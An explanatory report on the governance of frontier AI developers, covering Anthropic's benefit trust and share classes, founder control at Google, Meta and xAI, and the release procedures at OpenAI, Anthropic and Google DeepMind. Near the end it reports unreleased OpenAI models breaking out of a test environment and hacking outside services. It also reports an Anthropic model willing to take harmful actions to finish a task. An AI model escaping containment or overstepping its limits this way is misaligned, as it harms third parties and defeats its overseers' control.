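- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October 2026.

Anthropic describes the trust that Bernanke joined as working "to hold Anthropic to its mission". The trust's fifth seat was empty when Stubbs arrived. Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, in January. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer.

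#### The directors it has appointed

The trust was slow to fill its seats on the board. Its first appointee, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, joined in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in 2026. Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April gave the trust's appointees a majority for the first time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-written reference with inconsistent dates, places the final increase in the trust's power in November 2024. If that is right, the trust took well over a year to use its full rights.

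The majority ended soon afterwards, when Kreps resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), found that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three by other shareholders: the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred shares had chosen. The charter at the time normally gave the chief executive the casting vote in a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided the outcome if the board had split along those lines in the months before the share sale.

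The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston asked whether the trust really elects a majority, and answered "kinda". His caution seems right, because the prospectus promises the trust a majority of the *authorised* seats, and an empty seat carries no vote. Only the trustees can fill such a seat, so they are at least partly responsible for the delay.

#### What the trustees may not do

Anthropic's prospectus states that the trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy, according to Popular AI. The trustees choose directors and advise management on major decisions. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions.

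Both accounts could be accurate if the trust acts through its directors. loops reports that the pre-sale charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trust would then have time to ask its directors to stop the transaction.

If Anthropic's trustees opposed the release of a dangerous model, they could not order a halt themselves, because they have no general authority over operations. They could try to persuade management, and they could replace directors until the board ordered a halt. At OpenAI, by contrast, a committee of the Foundation can halt a release directly. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to leave such a decision to the board.

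### Could the founders strip the trust of its powers?

Until 2026, the main threat to the trust came from investors. Anthropic had included "failsafe" provisions that allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic reasoned that the trust was an experiment, and that the required supermajorities should rise as the company gained experience and the stakes grew. The newsletter AI Lab Watch examined these provisions in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

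By Longterm Wiki's reading of the charter, the threshold eventually reached 85% of the voting power, so holders of just over 15% could defeat a proposal. An alternative route required 75% of the founders' voting common stock. Amending the charter's provisions on the trust also required the approval of three-quarters of the board, so the trust's directors could block an amendment once they held a majority.

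loops found no provision in the pre-sale charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting its share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published.

The new share classes change who has power over Anthropic. Suppose the founders come to see the trust as an obstacle and want to end its right to elect four directors. Under Delaware's ordinary procedure for amending a charter, the proposal has to pass three stages.

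1. **The board must propose the amendment.** If the trust's four directors are all in place, they can refuse, and the trust can remove any who waver. An empty seat would make this defence weaker.
2. **Shareholders must approve it.** The founders can supply a majority with the Class F share alone, so public investors' votes make no difference.
3. **Any class whose special rights would suffer must approve it separately.** The trust holds the only Class T share, so it can refuse again.

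On this route the trust has two chances to stop the founders. But Mowshowitz, who worked through the full prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The founders have more than half of the general votes, and the employees vote through Class E, which excludes the founders. Together they do not need the votes of public investors. How much the employees can check the founders depends on the size of the Class E majority required. The cover page refers investors to "Description of Capital Stock" for the detailed terms.

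Under the earlier rule, people with enough money could in principle have ended the trust by buying shares. A hostile investor can no longer do this in a general vote, because ending the trust takes 85% of the votes and Class A has at most 49.9%. The exception is a deadlock among the founders. The Class F votes then follow Class A, so an 85% majority of Class A would become an 85% majority overall. The new structure therefore protects the trust well against outside investors, but much less well against the people who run the company.

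Employees could be a serious check on the founders. Many presumably joined because of Anthropic's mission, and they see more of the company than any trustee does. But they work for the founders, and most own shares whose value depends on the company's growth. If Anthropic's trust had Dario Amodei dismissed, employees might side with him, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in 2023, and unlike OpenAI's staff they would have a formal vote.

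### Criticisms of the trust

Some critics doubt that the trust has much power, because it could be overridden. The main reply is that a trust that nobody could remove would be dangerous too. Five people who choose their own successors could become careless or fall under someone else's influence, and nobody could correct them. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and an override limits that gamble. Stokel-Walker also reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties, which makes a sudden coup unlikely.

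This reply is more convincing for the old override than for the new one. Investors, employees and founders often want different things, so 85% of them would probably agree to override the trust only if it had failed badly. Founders and employees are much more likely to agree, and the trust exists partly to restrain decisions they might make together.

Anthropic has also drawn complaints about secrecy, because it invited the public to rely on the trust for three years without publishing the agreement that governs it. The charter also refers to an unpublished voting agreement, which loops suspected might require the trust to appoint directors in particular ways. In October 2026 Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic could fairly answer that its charter was available from the state of Delaware, and that its prospectus explains the structure and exposes the company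 to lawsuits if it misleads investors. Neither document replaces the trust agreement, which could contain an override or a restriction on the trustees that does not appear in the charter.

Mowshowitz questions the trust's expertise, and considers it a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The current trustees have made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. AI safety is still first on Anthropic's list of the expertise trustees should bring, but no trustee has been a specialist in it since Christiano left. Narasimhan and Liddell, who sat on the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus, are not specialists either.

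Anthropic's leaders defend the choice of Stubbs on other grounds. Daniela Amodei praised his record of following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", Kahn reports, and Shah pointed to his experience of running large scientific projects. This is a reasonable defence, since the trustees' main job is to judge people. Bernanke has also led an institution that must resist political pressure. But the trustees still need to recognise when management's account of a model is incomplete or too optimistic. OpenAI's former directors said they had struggled with this, and a board without its own technical knowledge has to rely more on what management tells it.

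Doubts about the trustees' independence have grown since Cuéllar joined the management he had overseen as a trustee, within about seven months of his appointment. Trustees have no shares in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the prospect of a senior job there could create another. Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly as a trustee. A waiting period before trustees can work for the company would address the concern.

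Management also has some influence over the board's composition. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from several rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to place Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations and governance, according to KSL. The trust makes the final decision on who fills its four seats, but it has never publicly opposed management, so outsiders have no example of how it would act in a dispute.

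### Does "Ben & Jerry's risk" apply?

Most of these critics fear that the trust is too weak. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter consider the problem from the investors' perspective. In a 2026 paper, they use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger posed by bodies that can overrule investors in the name of a mission while someone else bears the cost.

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states responded by selling or restricting their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee who would continue selling there. The independent board sued, and the two sides settled.

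OpenAI's 2023 crisis followed a similar pattern on a larger scale, since Altman's dismissal endangered the pending sale of employee shares. In both disputes, the people with money at stake largely got their way, although they had no right to remove the guardian. These cases suggest that a guardian's formal power can cost investors money and still fail to protect the mission.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic to be the better model. They thought Anthropic had not resolved the tension between mission and profit, but that a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust if it went badly wrong. Four months later, the founders' new voting rights had weakened that reason for preferring Anthropic, because investors cannot reach a supermajority of the general votes without the founders, except when the founders deadlock.

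The argument needs adjusting for Anthropic because its founders control the company. In Fried and Reiter's terms, the guardian is less likely to act alone against the business, because the founders and employees can overrule it. Investors instead face the risk that the founders themselves might sacrifice profits for the mission. At the offering price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, so the founders would share the loss, whereas trustees would not. That financial interest could reassure investors, but it is a reason for concern for people who want the trust to restrain the founders' commercial ambitions.

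The original argument will apply better once the founders leave. The Class F share will then expire, but Class T has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Public shareholders would gain real influence over the other three board seats, although staggered terms would slow them down. The trust would appoint most of the board and choose its own successors, and shareholders' ability to remove it would depend on which override provisions remain after the founders leave.

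## Who controls frontier AI work at Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers?

Most other frontier AI developers have no separate body to protect a mission, and founders usually hold control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together outvote all other shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg can do so alone at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI through his rocket company, SpaceX. In China, DeepSeek's founder appears to own most of the company, while a group of senior managers nominates most of Alibaba's board. DeepMind's founders tried to put their most powerful technology under a separate body's control, but Google ended the negotiations in 2021.

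### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for about $600 million. In 2019 the journalist Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that, before the sale, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control over any AGI DeepMind built so that Google could not take the technology unilaterally. One anonymous source told Hodson that the contract had solid legal force, and another said that all three founders sat on the board.

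This was in one way a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's trust, because the Ethics Board would have controlled the technology, not just the choice of directors. But it covered only AGI, which DeepMind had not built, and someone would have had to decide when a system qualified. The companies kept the board's membership secret, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

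DeepMind's founders also had informal power because many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. If Google interfered too much, it risked losing those researchers to competitors. OpenAI's staff later used the same kind of pressure against their board. But DeepMind depended on Google's money. In 2017, it lost £282 million and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services.

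DeepMind's health division showed how little protection an advisory body could offer. Suleyman had set up an Independent Review Panel because the division handled British patients' records. The panel could criticise the company in public but had no veto. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was window dressing and Suleyman had refused to give it the powers of non-executive directors. DeepMind said it did not recall this, and the panel's chair argued that its members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken had expected. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

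DeepMind's managers asked for a more independent legal structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofits use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. Singh's explanation is that Alphabet had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses. Instead of a new legal structure, DeepMind would have an ethics board, made up mostly of Google executives, to review its work.

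DeepMind's founders had wanted a body that could refuse Google, but Google's managers dominated the one they got. Neither company has published the 2014 agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it still applies or whether the Ethics Board ever made a decision.

### Where authority over Google's models lies today

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. He gave up that job on 5 August 2026 to become the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, now runs Google DeepMind as a senior vice president who reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The unit no longer has its own chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include Gemini model development, frontier research and the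 Gemini app, according to company memos quoted by 9to5Google (2026).

Employees told Fortune (2026) that the change moved power back to Google's headquarters in California. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) describes it as a further loss of autonomy for DeepMind. At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure, but said daily work in the lab would stay the same.

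The reshuffle partly formalised existing arrangements. According to Cai, Hassabis had begun handing management of Gemini to deputies shortly after the project started in 2023. Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Hassabis told staff he wanted time to focus on the big picture.

Still, Hassabis had real influence. Cai writes that he had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. If Cai is right, the laboratory has lost a leader with the standing to resist commercial demands. It lost him while Google was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because internal tests showed the model trailing in areas such as coding.

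Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific research. He said working outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, Nolan reports. Dean was promoting a new venture, in which Alphabet is an investor, but he had spent 27 years at Google and evidently thought a company's legal form affected the choices its researchers could make.

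### The founders' votes at Alphabet

Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and Page and Brin can together decide who sits on it. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, or 52.7% in total. They hold this majority through ten-vote Class B shares that make up only about 7% of Alphabet's stock. Neither has a majority alone, so each needs the support of the other or of other shareholders.

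Alphabet's shareholders elect all the directors every year and can remove them with or without cause. The board considers seven of its ten directors independent, including its chair, the computer scientist John Hennessy. Page chairs the board's executive committee, which also includes Brin and Pichai. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors have no duty to balance profit against a public benefit. A minority shareholder could sue if the founders enriched themselves at the company's expense, but courts usually defer to directors on business decisions such as when to release a product.

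In 2026 Alphabet shareholders proposed stronger board oversight of AI and equal votes for all shares. The board opposed both proposals. It argued that the full board already oversaw AI risk with help from its committees, including one it created in October 2025 for risk and compliance. It also argued that the existing share structure gave the company stability and the flexibility to compete. All ten shareholder proposals failed in June, and none could have passed if Page and Brin both voted against it.

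Brin's influence goes well beyond his votes. He sits on the parent company's board and has no executive title, but Cai reports that he told hundreds of employees in April 2026 that Google DeepMind must move faster. One source said he has also used his position as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems with little human work. Another told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Google declined to comment on Brin's role. The last two claims each rest on a single anonymous source, but if they are right, a major decision about AI development depends partly on a board member with no executive role.

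### Meta

Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman, chief executive and controlling shareholder. A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his share of the votes at more than 61%. Open MIC, a group that organises shareholder campaigns, says he owns 90% of the ten-vote Class B shares, which would give him about 55% of the votes, based on the shares at the 2026 annual meeting. Either figure is a majority, so although Meta's directors could legally dismiss him as chief executive, he could then replace them.

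Mark Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work in 2025 without needing the consent of a trust or foundation for the spending or the change in research leadership. In June Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer. Zuckerberg then brought Meta's AI teams together under Wang in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August Meta had split the division into four groups, for frontier models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. Some prominent researchers later left.

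Shareholders can ask for more oversight, and Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records how they voted in May 2026. The last column below is an estimate of support among holders of ordinary Class A shares, assuming that every Class B vote went against the proposal.

| Shareholder proposal | For | Against | Support | Estimated Class A support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the dual-class share structure | 1,312.7 million | 3,647.7 million | 26% | 85% |
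| Report on oversight of AI data use | 503.7 million | 4,446.9 million | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 327.5 million | 4,629.4 million | 7% | 21% |

Zuckerberg's extra votes defeated the first proposal, which would have passed with about 70% support if each share had one vote. The two AI proposals would have failed anyway, because most other shareholders seem to have opposed them too. Equal voting would make Zuckerberg more accountable to investors, but these investors showed little support for more scrutiny of AI.

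The election of directors is further evidence of who has control. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, kept his seat even though shareholders withheld 858.6 million votes from him. On the same assumption about Class B, that was about 56% of the Class A votes.

### xAI

Musk set up xAI in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that the company had given up that status by May 2024. Musk was by then accusing OpenAI of abandoning its own public purpose. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known more than a year later. The change may have had little practical effect, because few shareholders other than Musk could have enforced the public-benefit duty.

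Two mergers then changed who owned the company. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, in a deal that reportedly valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies in each deal. xAI's investors now own a smaller share of a much larger company that also launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network.

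The SpaceX deal has mixed effects on disclosure. Private companies publish very little about their finances or shareholders, and xAI's results are harder to separate once they are combined with a larger group's. But SpaceX had told its staff in December 2025 that it was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Listed companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, must publish audited accounts, major risks and the voting power of their largest shareholders. Those rules apply to the group as a whole and would not require SpaceX to explain how its AI laboratory decides to release a model.

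Musk held roughly 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes before the merger, according to regulatory filings. That voting power lets him choose the directors who would have to overrule him. Effective pressure has come from governments instead. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, created sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and X restricted the editing of photographs of real people. Governments acted only after the harm was done, and they could act because the product was public. They would have had much more trouble detecting a dangerous model that xAI used only internally.

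### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek, a private company, publishes detailed technical papers but almost nothing about its governance. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made his money at High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded, which also funded DeepSeek's early work. News organisations that examined Chinese company records in early 2025 found that he controlled about 84% of DeepSeek. In 2023, Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that venture capitalists wanted quick commercial returns, which did not suit a company focused on research. His stake would let him ignore such pressure, and no one inside the company is publicly known to have the power to overrule him.

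Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, discloses far more because it lists its shares in New York and Hong Kong. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of mainly senior managers at Alibaba and related companies, has the right to nominate a simple majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Shareholders can change these rights only with 95% of the votes cast at a meeting.

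Like Anthropic's trust, Alibaba's partnership chooses its own members and can fill most of the board without owning most of the company. But Alibaba's partners, unlike Anthropic's trustees, are mostly managers and must own shares in the company. The partners could remove a chief executive who lost their confidence, but the arrangement doesn't make AI safety a reason to do so.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is private. Alibaba reported investing about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company by early 2024, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that stake. Moonshot has not published the voting agreements between its founder, Yang Zhilin, and his investors, so outsiders can't say who would win a dispute. Outsiders know more about Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, because it had to name its main shareholders when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its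 backers include investment funds owned by local governments.

The Chinese state can overrule any of the Chinese developers. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. In 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Neither action concerned AI, but the halted listing shows that officials can stop a major corporate plan at short notice.

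How the state uses this power over AI developers is much less clear. Companies must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public, and company law requires them to accommodate Communist Party organisations. News reports in 2025, citing unnamed sources, described limits on foreign travel by some DeepSeek employees. None of this shows whether officials take part in decisions about training models or would put safety ahead of national competitiveness.

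### Who could stop the chief executive?

| Developer | Who could remove or overrule the chief executive | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board, by replacing the company's directors; its safety committee can halt a release | The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within five days |
| Anthropic | The board, most of whose seats the trust fills | None |
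| Google | Alphabet's board, if Page and Brin support it | None |
| Meta | The board in law, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | None |
| xAI | SpaceX's board in law, but Musk controls the votes | No internal case; governments forced limits on Grok in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Apparently no one inside the company; the Chinese state | None |
| Alibaba | The board, most of whose members the partnership nominates; the Chinese state | Regulators halted the Ant listing in 2020, though not over AI |

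Private disagreements may have changed decisions at any of these companies. But a mission guardian is publicly known to have tried to remove a frontier AI developer's chief executive only once, and the attempt failed. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore differ from the others mainly in what their mission guardians could do. A director at Meta or SpaceX who thought a model too dangerous could argue against releasing it, but the same person would control both the release decision and the director's seat on the board.

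A founder with a majority of the votes could also use that power to slow development. Page and Brin could tell Pichai to delay a model for a year at great cost to Alphabet, and no investor could vote them out. Founder control would then protect safety better than a board that feared its shareholders. That protection would last only as long as the founders wanted it, and by Cai's account Brin has spent 2026 urging Google to go faster.

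## Who decides whether a model is trained, released or held back?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety framework. At both companies, staff test models and advise on the results, and the board could step in, though no public record shows either board stopping a release. Both companies held back powerful models in 2026, but their written rules only partly explain why.

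### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical capability could open new ones. OpenAI may not release a model with a High capability until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model has a Critical capability, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

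OpenAI staff test the model and write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several departments, reviews both reports, judges how much risk remains and advises management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Management can accept or reject the advice. The 2025 version of the framework doesn't name the group's members. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports only that a staff member named Agarwal had been leading the group for two months when OpenAI published that version.

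It is less clear who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). This matters because the advisory group relies largely on the testers' reports. If the testers have too little time or expertise, the group and everyone above it will be judging from poor evidence.

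#### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ranks above management. Altman was one of its first members. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI turned it into a board oversight committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*). Zico Kolter became its chair, and the committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation.

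The attorneys general of California and Delaware recorded the committee's powers in their 2025 agreements with OpenAI. The committee can require extra safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It can therefore overrule management without showing that anyone broke the framework. Its explicit power to halt covers releases, and it is less certain whether the committee could also stop a training run. This uncertainty matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

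Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had added particular safeguards. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has never objected to a release or has raised objections that management quietly accepted.

Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the mission-only rule for directors' safety decisions the most important of the states' 20 concessions. But management makes most release decisions under the framework, so the rule will have little effect on a release unless the directors choose to consider it.

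OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Under this framework, it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable by "holistic judgment", so the rule depends heavily on who does the judging. Material changes to the document go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

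### Anthropic's chain of decision

Anthropic's process centres on the Risk Report, a document it publishes every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets out the steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.
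3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.
4. They send the report, their decision and the staff's comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the trust therefore normally hear about a decision after management has made it. Their one veto concerns "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. Under the July text, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes a lower threshold, with the veto applying when a decision rests "partly" on marginal risk. The policy also leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer,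 so he may be able to decide whether the veto over his own decision applies.

Outside that situation, the trust's role is mostly advisory. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly and consult it on changes to the policy, which the board approves. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026). Without such a request, Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a model could automate AI research and the published report omits information that matters for judging the risk.

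The timing of Risk Reports also limits what the board and trust can do, because Anthropic can launch a model between two reports. It has to publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If a model that only its own staff use is significantly riskier, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after reaching that conclusion.

Anthropic made its co-founder Jared Kaplan Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. If he still holds the post, both people who approve releases are among the controlling founders. They may well disagree about a model, but the policy does not specify what happens if they do.

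### Google DeepMind's chain of decision

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels can go on general release only after a governance body accepts a written argument that it is safe. Google's examples of such bodies were Google DeepMind's councils for AGI safety and for responsibility, and a Google council for trust and compliance.

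This is a real approval step, but Google did not specify which council makes the final decision or what happens if Alphabet's chief executive disagrees with it. The framework also gives Alphabet's board no vote. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclose much more about who is responsible.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Internal teams, with some outside testers | Internal experts, with some outside testers | Mainly internal teams |
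| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The experts who draft the Risk Report | Not specified |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal council |
| Who can veto | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board and the trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Not specified |
| What the board sees | Whatever its safety committee receives or asks for | Each approved Risk Report, and quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy | Not specified |

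The table covers only powers in the safety frameworks. A board can also use its ordinary authority over the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

### Two early tests of procedure

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before the public used them. Late that year Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on a small group of Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

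Kokotajlo's account is unusually well supported because the company he accused eventually conceded the main facts. Microsoft made the decision, and neither company told the public at the time. The written procedure failed because the joint board could review only what the two companies brought to it.

The GPT-4o case is more ambiguous. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and in July The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. One unnamed source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team, also unnamed, said the time had been tight but sufficient. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

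In this case OpenAI seems to have followed the formal steps, but whoever set the launch date also determined how much the testers could find out. None of the published frameworks gives testers the right to move a launch date, so a tester who needs another week has to persuade the people who chose it.

### Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company decided to withhold the model from the general public and give access only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

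Anthropic published its reasons and a long system card, in which it stated that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and the automation of research, but none for cyberattacks. Management therefore made the decision at its own discretion and could have released the model widely without breaking the policy.

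Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had revised the policy to make clear that it could pause development even when no rule required it. This flexibility is useful because a list of thresholds written in advance will miss some dangers. But because such pauses are optional, a less cautious future chief executive could decide against them and still comply with the policy.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed that summer about how much restraint was necessary. Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's own findings make this claim hard to accept in full. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had found its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live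 internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to finish its task.

### OpenAI pauses its largest training run

OpenAI's pause began with a breach in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, some of its unreleased models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the breach). OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work piece by piece. The main decisions over the following weeks were:

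- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model that it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements.
- On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, on the models it planned to deploy next. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold.
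- On 28 August, it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged the safeguards good enough for release.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

These dates come from OpenAI's own posts, mainly *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI described the new safeguards in detail in these posts but did not say who made the decisions, or mention advice from the Safety Advisory Group or a review by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the framework, Altman or his delegate would have made the decisions, but OpenAI did not confirm this in the posts or say whether anyone disagreed.

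#### How much did the framework require?

The framework partly determined how OpenAI handled Astra. It requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, and OpenAI treated Astra as potentially Critical before it was certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites this requirement as the reason for protecting the model even in internal use, and adds that staff paused any work that fell short until they had fixed it.

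But the rule did not determine what OpenAI should do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had to work out controls for the first Critical model while already training it. It also told reporters that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

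The hold on the largest run depended even more on OpenAI's discretion. The run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller experiments that the models would behave as intended. It described this as part of an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". When it restarted the run, it said new safety and security requirements were in place but did not publish the results that justified the restart, so outsiders can't check whether the run met a standard that OpenAI had set beforehand.

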